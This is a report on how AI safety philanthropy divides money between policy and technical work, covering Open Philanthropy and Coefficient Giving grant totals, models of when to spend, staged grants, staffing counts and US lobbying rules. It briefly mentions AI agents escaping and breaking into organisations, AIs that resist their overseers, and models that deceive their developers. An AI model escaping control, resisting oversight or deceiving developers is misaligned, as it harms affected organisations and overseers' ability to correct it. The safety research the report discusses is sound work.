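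Europe's small staff is a further reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission was reportedly planning to open formal proceedings by December, but that would be easy to do. A large fine, or a restriction on a model, would be stronger evidence, since the Commission would have to defend it in court and against President Trump. Even so, a fine might reflect European resentment of American companies more than an understanding of the danger.

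How a company reacts to a serious incident can be just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. The company may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have wanted to look cooperative while regulators decided how to respond. A better test would be whether OpenAI still supports the changes once legislators have written the expensive provisions. Such reactions also show how institutions respond to accidents, which may be quite different from how they respond to a policy group's briefing paper.

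Verified international commitments would be the most informative sign of the three, and so far there are none. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue, with the first meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Around the same time, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

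Leaders can make a spoken promise whether or not they intend to keep it, so the promise is very weak evidence of what they will do. A written limit with inspections would be stronger evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would try to avoid it. But even a verified promise about who gives military orders would be weak evidence of whether either country would slow down to make AI safer.

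### What waiting costs

The strongest of these signs may be years away, and unspent money funds no safety research in the meantime. Suppose the foundation could be certain of institutions' competence after a year, but there is a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes any unspent money useless. Holding back the whole budget would be worth 0.9 × 7.06, or 6.36 units, which is less than the 6.73 from spending it all immediately.

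Ignoring interest, the best plan is to spend about two-thirds of the budget now, mostly on technical work, and keep about a third, which gives a value of 6.83. The foundation would want at least 36 per cent of its budget in technical work whatever it learned, so it can spend that part at once. If the year would bring only the evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, the best reserve shrinks to about 12 per cent of the budget and adds only about 0.2 per cent to the result. On these numbers, it is rarely worth waiting for a slightly better estimate of governments' competence.

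The calculation also assumes that a dollar given next year will do as much good as one given this year. Coefficient Giving thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and make plans. This probably applies especially to policy groups, whose staff need time to win officials' trust. The study that helped Senator Nunn in 1991, for example, came out of years of foundation grants, and nobody could have commissioned it in the week he needed it.

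### Spending early or keeping a reserve

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord weighed the reasons for working on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) now against the reasons for waiting. His main reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone might spend a decade making AI safer and then discover that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulating AI research was more important. She could have achieved more by working later, when she knew more about what mattered.

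Ord's reasons for acting early apply mainly to other kinds of work. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. Skills, political influence and better organisation remain useful for years. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, so an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence, so a large number of people who join late cannot do all the stages at once. Ord was least certain about this reason.

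He concluded that people should begin by building resources that suit many purposes, such as money, advocates and political influence, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. He found it plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. This distinction applies to both policy and technical work. A group that can advise officials on any AI question stays useful, but a bill or safety method designed for this year's models may soon be out of date.

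Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. The experts in a survey he cited gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent of them gave 2050, so he assumed most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. By 2026, Coefficient Giving had a team working out what to do if transformative AI arrived within a few years. If it does arrive that soon, Ord's reasoning favours specific research and policies now, because people can see the problem more clearly and growth has less time to pay off.

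He added Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some direct work early even when the danger seems distant, in case it comes sooner than expected. If it does, few people will have worked on it, so each will have made a larger difference.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to quantify the choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, one funder divides its capital each year between research, influence over how others develop AI, and savings. Research and influence together raise the chance of success slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They searched for the spending schedule that gave the best overall chance of success.

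Cook and Corlouer estimate how fast a funder should spend its capital over the 2020s if making AGI go well is moderately difficult. The best rate is about 30 per cent a year if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12 per cent if it is 2040, and 10 per cent if it is 2050. They put the actual rate in 2022 at no more than 3 per cent. In most of their scenarios, the funder should divide the money about equally between research and influence. If either can fully replace the other, nearly all of the money should go to research, which is cheaper on their figures. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend quickly on influence, because it starts with less influence than research.

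In their model, influence can also become more expensive as other people compete for it. This has probably happened. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written while they led Open Philanthropy, Berger and Oehlsen note that AI's growing economic importance has produced a "well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts. A foundation that waits for better evidence about governments may have to pay more to influence them.

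*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model that favours slower spending. In it, a funder who thinks AGI very unlikely this decade should invest everything, because the returns will pay for more research later and leave money for other good causes. Within a few decades of the median date, the funder should spend about 3 per cent a year. Cook and Corlouer's highest figure, 35 per cent, is more than ten times that, so the foundation could not simply adopt either model's rate, but both models imply faster spending as AGI gets closer.

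#### Money for an emergency

A sudden crisis is probably the best reason to hold a reserve. Cook and Corlouer's model can include a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming. If the warning lasts a year and funders spend 20 per cent of their money in that time, the model's measure of success is 56 per cent higher than with no warning. Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm also makes it optimal in the model to spend faster beforehand. The inputs are guesses, and Cook and Corlouer say that the model handles research by other people poorly and doesn't let diminishing returns change over time.

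The foundation might therefore keep some money for the weeks after a serious accident, when governments may briefly listen. That money will achieve little unless somebody already has a proposal and knows whom to call. A small reserve alongside well-funded groups seems better than a large reserve instead of them.

### How funders buy information

Some grants both do good and teach the funder something. In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) argues that if two projects seem equally good, a funder should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because she will learn more from it. For example, if one coin is untested and another has landed heads in about half of a million throws, a sensible person gives each a 50 per cent chance of landing heads next time. But five heads in a row should change her mind only about the untested coin. Askell calls her belief about the well-tested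 coin more "resilient". Askell makes the same case in a later book chapter, *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019).

The foundation's even odds that institutions are competent are much more like the odds on the untested coin, because governments have faced few serious AI incidents. But Askell's case for finding out first also requires that the answer be useful many times and that delay do little harm.

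Askell's example is a new drug that will add either two or ten years to a patient's life, with equal probability, while existing drugs add five on average. A doctor who prescribes the new drug without testing it gives patients six years on average. Running a trial first, and switching back if the new drug proves worse, raises the average to 7.5. The trial costs $5,000 and each treatment costs $100. Askell says the trial is worthwhile with more than 2,000 patients, though on a fixed budget the threshold seems to be about 250 on her figures. Similarly, a funder who learns in 2028 how governments behave may have few funding decisions left to improve if transformative AI arrives in 2030.

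#### Strategy research, forecasts and disagreement

Open Philanthropy funded this kind of research from the start of its AI policy programme. Muehlhauser funded GovAI, a research organisation, partly to learn which policy goals would be good to achieve. In 2020 he had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about their effects were still changing. He also funded scholarships and career advice, which would be useful whatever the researchers concluded.

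Forecasting is a newer and larger expense. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is more than double what the funder had given Epoch in the previous four years. It comes to about $23 million a year, or roughly 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The study in the two-state example was worth 3 per cent of the budget, so 2 per cent looks reasonable. But Epoch mainly measures AI, so its work helps a funder judge how long it can wait and is much less useful for predicting how officials will behave.

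Funders can also pay people who disagree with each other. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers on whether AI helps people make biological weapons, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the think tank RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. The papers looked at somewhat different conditions, so both could be right. Still, a funder that had backed only the first group would have had less reason to question its result.

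#### Pilots and staged grants

A staged grant lets the funder stop when a project fails. Suppose a new policy group wants $3 million over three years. It has a 40 per cent chance of doing 90 units of good and otherwise does none, so the full grant yields 36 units on average, or 12 per $1 million. A foundation that can get 15 per $1 million elsewhere should refuse. Now suppose the foundation pays $1 million for the first year and renews only if the group is succeeding. The average cost drops to $1.8 million while the average benefit stays at 36 units, so the grant yields 20 per $1 million and is better than the foundation's alternative.

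This calculation holds only if the first year shows whether the group will succeed. A software project might show that within a year, but a policy group can do excellent work for years before any government needs it. A funder who had judged the research behind the Nunn-Lugar programme by its first year would probably have stopped paying for it. Short grants also make it hard to hire good people, who may not want to leave a secure job for twelve months of funding.

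Coefficient Giving uses both approaches. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, because it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. Committing a large sum at the start gives up some chance to learn in return for speed, which makes sense if the funder thinks only a few years remain.

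The researcher with three job offers could use the government fellowship as a pilot. In a year among officials, she would see how they treat outside advice, which she could not learn from laws and budgets. But she would learn about only one office, and she might find it harder to return to machine learning research if the field had advanced while she was away.

#### Has it changed any decisions?

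Funders have published little about whether information gathered before committing changed how they divided their money. Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Berger and Oehlsen present this as a sign of openness, but they do not name a grant that it made or refused because of the paper.

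Coefficient Giving's 2026 account of its faster grantmaking comes closest to a retrospective. The head of its AI safety work writes that rapid progress in AI, including what he saw in his own daily use of it, shortened his estimate of the time left. He gives this and the expected arrival of new donors as reasons for larger grants and quicker decisions. He does not describe moving money between policy and technical work because of anything Coefficient Giving had learned about the competence of governments.

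## How money and people have been divided, 2015 to 2026

We would expect a funder to move money towards policy work if it came to believe that governments respond well to outside effort. Open Philanthropy's record does not clearly show such a shift. It made large policy grants from 2019, but it more than tripled its technical grants in 2025 and has published no yearly total for policy. The reasons it gave for these changes also had at least as much to do with whom it could hire as with how governments behaved.

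### Training people before choosing a plan

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, mostly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which Berger and Oehlsen recall as very bold for its time. The field was tiny, and Open Philanthropy didn't know which technical methods or policies would help. It mostly paid for academic research, new research centres and training programmes, and it let grantees choose their own approach. Many grantees disagreed about what the danger was, which Open Philanthropy saw as an advantage.

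These grants worked as a hedge, but they are hard to sort into policy and technical work because nobody knew in 2016 which of the two a student would end up doing. The largest grant of those years, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, was an attempt to influence the company.

### The growth of policy grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises American officials on AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community.

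Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains its grant to the center. Open Philanthropy expected people to demand government action on AI more and more often, with results that would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It thought good advisers would be useful whatever those details turned out to be. It also thought national security officials worried too much about staying ahead of other countries and too little about accidents and arms races.

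The CSET grant was mainly a bet that officials would listen to CSET's advice, since the money would be wasted if they ignored it. It was not a bet on regulation, because Open Philanthropy thought heavy government involvement in AI might be premature and harmful, and listed the chance that CSET would lead to such involvement among the grant's risks.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing the total to about $102 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. It said the money would cover 2019 to 2025, or roughly $15 million a year.

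Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, explained the wider policy programme in 2020. Uncertainty about whether policies would help or harm had left him with few goals that seemed clearly good. Besides research into goals and support for careers, he funded advice and training for officials, including grants to CSET and to the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. He also funded some research and advocacy for particular goals, the only kind of work that required him to know what he wanted governments to do. One of these goals, better methods for gaining high confidence that an advanced AI system will work as intended, is as much technical as political.

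Few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI, so he was willing to fund work done for other reasons, such as studies of where computer chips come from, if it had a decent chance of helping.

"A shift toward governance" is a fair description of 2019 to 2021 if governance includes research, training and advice. By 2023 this work seemed to be having an effect. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* credits its grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI. "Contributing" could mean anything from drafting a clause to attending a meeting, so this is much weaker evidence of influence than Soskis's history of the Nunn-Lugar law.

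### A count of the grants from 2022 to 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a forum post, covers the grants in Open Philanthropy's public list that were filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The writer sorted them into "policy" and "non-policy", then divided the non-policy grants by topic, such as evaluations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and field-building. The writer classified most grants by name alone and warned that the results contained errors.

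| Year | Non-policy grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

On these figures, spending fell by 83 per cent in two years. The writer found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, and 68 per cent of that money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do.

The real fall was probably smaller, because the count dates from October 2024, before the year was over. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put technical grants for all of 2024 at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks (*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025). A later figure for the same year is $46 million. Those totals leave $21 million to $25 million for everything else, 60 to 66 per cent below the count for 2022. The comparison is rough, because the forum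 writer's figures include field-building and Berger's may not.

Leaving out evaluations also makes the decline look steeper than it was. American and British officials were already using some of the benchmarks to test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or start a pandemic. A grant for such a test pays for technical work whose results may matter most to regulators.

The post gives yearly totals only for non-policy grants, so it shows that technical work shrank but not that the money went to policy. Policy's share of the total may have risen in these years only because the technical programme shrank.

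A yearly total is a poor guide to the trend. An earlier analysis, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the annual totals for all AI grants and found growth of about $9 million a year, but the line explained only 40 per cent of the variation. A single large grant can distort a year. For example, the database counts all of CSET's first $55 million in 2019, although Georgetown had five years to spend it. The line predicted $105 million for 2025, but the actual figure was more than three times that, even without counting policy grants as such.

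### Why technical spending was slow

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had been too slow in its technical spending and was "playing catchup". He attributed this mainly to its difficulty hiring senior people who could judge technical projects and its disappointment with earlier technical grants.

Open Philanthropy had great trouble hiring people to make technical safety grants. Ajeya Cotra, who began making these grants in November 2022, was for a time the only person there who worked mainly on them. A search for an experienced outsider to lead the work failed. Peter Favaloro, who took over the programme in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding.

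That finding complicates the admission, because if there were few good projects, more grantmakers would not have found many more, at least not quickly. But researchers may not write proposals when they know that the largest funder has almost nobody to read them. The response to the 2025 call for proposals supports this second explanation, since Open Philanthropy made more than 200 technical grants that year. It doesn't settle the matter, because AI models had also become much more useful to study by then.

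Berger thinks Open Philanthropy noticed this change in the models too late. Researchers who once had to theorise about an AI that deceives its developers could now look for deception in a real system and test remedies. This raised the marginal return on technical work, but Open Philanthropy was still judging such work by the results of older grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small fund with several donors, had been funding technical projects before Open Philanthropy scaled up, and Open Philanthropy later said it was glad that somebody had.

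AI information security, such as preventing the theft of a company's models, was neglected along with technical research. Open Philanthropy recognised the importance of information security early on, but in recent years nobody there had clear responsibility for it.

Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 disappointing. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, the US Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation, and a well-organised lobby against safety rules appeared. Berger had not predicted how strong the opposition would be, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overstepping.

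Evidence of lower government responsiveness gave funders some reason to move towards technical work at this point. Open Philanthropy did increase its support for technical work, but Berger justified the increase by the growing returns to technical research and did not present it as a retreat from policy. His disappointment with governments may have influenced the decision, though he did not say so.

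### From $46 million to $157 million

Technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. The call for proposals had promised at least $40 million. By then Berger thought that technical work needed money and people, and that a lack of useful lines of research was no longer the main problem.

In the same year Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen described Open Philanthropy's AI work as having three pillars. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and where the technology is going. Safeguards are technical or legal measures that make the worst outcomes less likely. Capacity means having enough skilled people and effective organisations to respond. Each pillar contains both technical and policy work, as these examples from Berger and Oehlsen and from Open Philanthropy show.

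| Pillar | Technical example | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills | CSET's data on AI investment and computer chips |
| Safeguards | Redwood Research's work on controlling AIs that resist their overseers | Think-tank research on securing chips and models |
| Capacity | Scholarships for doctoral students in AI safety | Fellowships in government offices |

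Open Philanthropy could therefore change the balance between policy and technical work without the change showing up in its own categories.

Open Philanthropy's attitude to regulation had changed more visibly. In 2019 it worried that drawing attention to AI might bring rules too early, and in 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of policies to support. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen named examples of policy work they valued, including California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress. They still opposed much AI regulation, and were typically sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. But Open Philanthropy had become more willing to say which laws it liked, and grant totals can't measure this kind of shift toward governance.

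### Spending in 2026

The totals grew much faster in 2026. Coefficient Giving's figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a broader category than technical safety alone. It committed $168 million in this category in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

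Three of the grants it has announced are very large:

- Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made.
- Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI is due to receive $68 million over three years, partly for new work on the economics of AI.

Redwood's grant comes to at least $35 million a year, more than twice CSET's average. Technical groups now need large budgets for computing power, which think tanks don't, and they compete for staff with companies that can pay millions of dollars a year. Even a funder that cared equally about policy and technical work would probably spend more on the technical side, so the difference doesn't show that Coefficient Giving thinks Redwood is more than twice as important.

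Policy work seems to have been growing too. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney in 2026 to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Its open call for governance proposals closed in January, but it said it expected its governance giving to keep growing that year, though it did not say how much it would spend. It also planned to spend more staff time looking for gaps itself and less waiting for applications. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reposted the notice describing these plans.

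#### Why subtraction doesn't give the policy share

Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to an outside count of its public grants. This total and the $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding cover different things, so the $49 million difference between them does not show how much went to policy.

| Figure for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
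|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $157 million | Technical research grants |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | The above, plus security and training people |
| Outside count | About $400 million | Public grants from two funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general |

Fieldbuilding includes some policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications from people building capacity in AI governance as well as technical research. The $351 million may therefore include money to train future officials.

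The outside count also misses many grants. It found 226 grants across the two funds, although Coefficient Giving says it made more than 200 in technical safety alone. Berger warned in 2025 that the public database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of Open Philanthropy's work, because it generally left out grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. The gap may be larger for policy than for technical work, since some policy groups need donors other than Good Ventures.

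Some grants could also count as either technical or governance work. Epoch AI publishes data and designs benchmarks, which looks technical, but in 2025 Berger included it among the governance team's grantees. Reclassifying Epoch's $68 million would change any estimate of policy funding by more than the $49 million left by subtraction.

The record does not support one long shift toward governance. Policy grants grew quickly from 2019. Technical grants then shrank, partly because there were too few people to make them, and grew very fast from 2025. Policy spending may well have risen throughout, but a funder can increase its policy budget every year while giving policy a smaller share of the total.

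### Diversification and equal marginal returns

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger describes a "diversified approach" to AI. He also writes that the organisation has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds.

If returns diminish, the two approaches usually give similar advice, which is to fund both policy and technical work. They differ when a funder can't estimate the returns. Nobody knows how much good the last policy grant did, and some grants may have done harm. Funders therefore can't equalise returns very precisely. Spreading the money is a rough substitute, and it sacrificed little in the two-state example.

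Berger's letter describes another difficulty with comparing the last dollar in each fund. He thinks many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far better than the weakest grant it was willing to make. These projects did not exist until its staff found a founder or helped build the organisation, so the comparison would never have revealed them.

A grantmaker can sometimes do more good by moving less money. In an invented example, a funder can always find projects that do 15 units of good per $1 million, and one of its grantmakers has six months to spare. She could give an extra $20 million to existing groups that do 16 units per $1 million, which gains 20 units over the funder's usual alternative. Or she could help to start an organisation that needs only $5 million but does 40 units per $1 million, which gains 125 units, more than six times as much.

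If staff time is scarcer than money, a funder's budget is a poor guide to its priorities. Hiring one person to run policy work in Washington could matter more than a large grant. Berger also warns that funders who build organisations to fit their own plans may start treating grantees like subcontractors, whereas funders who only ask whether a project is good enough can stay open to ideas they would never have had themselves.

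In 2025, Berger called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend much faster on AI. By March 2026 he described it as eager to do so, but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could absorb money later. Giving was on course to rise dramatically anyway. Resolution allowed funders to support a new organisation and increase giving at the same time, since it could use $160 million.

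Marginal returns are not equal across the field, at least by Open Philanthropy's estimate. In October 2025 it said it could typically offer other donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract those donors, so the range may be too high. But a gap is plausible, because Good Ventures turns down some kinds of grant that Open Philanthropy would recommend, including some to conservative groups that work on AI policy. Moving money around within Good Ventures' budget would not fund those grants.

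Coefficient Giving explicitly hedges against uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Claire Zabel leads its short-timelines team, and its other AI teams, organised by subject, cover a range of possible dates. Neither of its two 2026 accounts describes a similar team for a world in which governments fail to act. A foundation worried mainly about institutions would want to know which grants Coefficient Giving would still make in that world.

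### The other main funders

Other funders are growing too. The figures below come from funders' announcements and outside estimates. Figures marked "est." are guesses or extrapolations, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Priorities within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m (est.) | Over $1bn | Technical safety, policy, security, training people |
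| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m | $350m (est.) | Advice to large donors, and its own funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m (est.) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m (est.) | $100m | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AIs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $20m–$40m | Reducing extinction risk, including limits on AI development |
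| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m (est.) | Academic research on AI safety |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Open funding rounds several times a year |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10m (est.) | Not known | Urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m (est.) | Small, fast grants in public view |

On these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of this money falls from about 73 per cent in 2025 to about 56 per cent in 2026. The fall itself is more believable than its size. Longview's estimate is based on the assumption that Longview will give as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's own forecast of over $1 billion may leave out much of its policy work, in which case its true share is higher.

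The newer money is not clearly meant for policy work. The OpenAI Foundation's list is mostly technical, and because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, it would be an awkward sponsor for anyone who wants to regulate the company. Schmidt Sciences pays for academic research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans furthest towards policy. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, among other restrictions. But the fund's expected 2026 budget is about 3 per cent of Coefficient Giving's.

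The Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants, closed in 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Coefficient Giving committed ten times that total in August 2026 alone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a successor that will fund both technical safety and governance, usually through grants of less than $150,000. The new fund started with about $1 million, and its organisers hope to raise much more. They argue that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small.

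The totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The funders in the table add up to only about $550 million a year later, even though Coefficient Giving had by then more than doubled its giving in its main AI category. The estimate presumably includes donors or projects that the table leaves out.

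A still wider definition of AI policy would include money with different aims. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a joint fund that supports democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. Some of that work could strengthen the institutions that must handle catastrophic risks, but the hypothetical foundation shouldn't count it as money already spent on preventing those risks.

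### Technical and policy staff

Headcounts are the best evidence of a shift toward governance. In the latest published count, from September 2025, an estimated 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. Its author had estimated in 2022 that the numbers were about 300 and 100. The non-technical share of the field rose from a quarter to about 45 per cent.

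Part of that jump probably comes from better counting. Going from 100 to 500 people in three years requires growth of about 71 per cent a year, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) finds growth of only about 30 per cent a year in the non-technical field. Roughly 60 per cent of the non-technical staff on one version of the list work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations will have grown, but the earlier estimate of 100 people was almost certainly too low. If the field grew by 30 per cent a year to reach 500 people in 2025, it had about 230 in 2022. The non-technical share that year would then have been closer to 43 per cent, and the balance would hardly have changed by 2025.

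The lists have other weaknesses. The author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, checked their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety. A researcher at one Cambridge centre, listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI. The lists also omit academics who study AI safety outside safety organisations, and several Chinese groups. Correcting the Cambridge figure would lower the non-technical count, and adding the missing researchers would probably raise the technical one.

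Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how philanthropists divide their money. About a sixth of the non-technical staff on the list work for the European AI Office or government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Governments pay them, so their posts reflect baseline action more than any donor's priorities. The technical list likewise includes researchers paid by AI companies.

These figures give the researcher with three job offers reason to doubt any general claim that policy work is short of people. She would do better to ask each employer how many applicants with her training it has turned away. The foundation has a harder problem, because its decision in the two-state example depended on whether other funders put 20 or 30 per cent of their money into policy, and the public record doesn't show which. It could ask the largest funders, starting with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient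 Giving could answer most of the question by publishing a yearly total for its policy grants and the rules it used to count them.

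## What policy money can and cannot buy

A laboratory can run the same experiment on AI deception whoever pays for it. A group that asks senators to vote for a bill has less freedom, because the senators may care who its donors are and American law limits what some donors can pay for. If the hypothetical foundation decides to spend its whole $10 million on policy, it still has to determine which policy work it can fund.

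### Lobbying, elections and the tax code

Most American think tanks and training programmes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, these charities must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation, can't be a substantial part of their work. Advising the Commerce Department on a chip export rule doesn't count as lobbying, nor does teaching congressional staff how AI models work without taking a view on a bill.

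Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a fixed limit under section 501(h). The limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $2 million a year, the top of Open Philanthropy's usual range for governance grants, could spend $250,000 on lobbying. At most a quarter of that could go on urging the public to contact legislators. A think tank that spends $17 million a year reaches the ceiling, so growing doesn't let it spend more on lobbying.

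Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. Under section 4945, a foundation owes a 20 per cent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, including grants earmarked for it, and a much larger tax if it doesn't correct the mistake. In practice, foundations treat this as a ban. They can still pay for non-partisan research on a bill, or technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. They can also support a charity that does some lobbying, provided they don't earmark the money for it. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $150,000 of lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $850,000. Under these rules, a foundation could easily have funded Ashton Carter's study of Soviet nuclear weapons, but it might have needed a lawyer's advice before funding the days he spent drafting a bill with senators' aides.

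Groups that want to lobby freely usually organise under section 501(c)(4), which lets them lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose and do some campaigning, as long as campaigning isn't their main activity. But their donors get no charitable deduction. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar she gives to a charity, a $1 million gift to a think tank costs her $650,000. At the same cost to her, she could give a 501(c)(4) group only $650,000, so that group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. People often get this rule wrong. A reader had to correct Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, more than once after it described political giving as a way to avoid tax.

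In the 2026 elections, individuals could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. They could give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on advertising for or against candidates if it doesn't coordinate with them. Charities and private foundations could not give to either candidates or super PACs.

### Whose money it is

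Even when a grant is legal, the donor's name can make it less useful to the group that receives it. Open Philanthropy explained in October 2025 that policy groups benefit from donors who fit their political setting. Conservative groups are more credible with identifiably conservative donors, as are groups working on European policy with European donors. For this reason, Open Philanthropy mostly advised other donors on their own giving and seldom pooled their money. At the time, it was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

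Good Ventures would not fund some promising conservative groups at all. Other groups would accept its money but wanted each donor to supply only a minority of their budget. Such a group can be short of money even when the field's largest funder is eager to give it more.

#### The estimate of two to five times

Open Philanthropy published no calculation for its claim that it could offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, but it gave four reasons:

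- Good Ventures declined some outstanding grants.
- Many groups needed a wider range of donors.
- Independent donors could correct Open Philanthropy's mistakes.
- The whole field had too little money for the size of the risk.

The last of these is a reason to give to AI safety, but it doesn't explain why a dollar from an outside donor should do more than one from Good Ventures, since both go to the same underfunded field. The third is plausible, but Open Philanthropy can hardly have measured the value of correcting mistakes it had not yet noticed. The estimate must therefore rest mainly on the first two.

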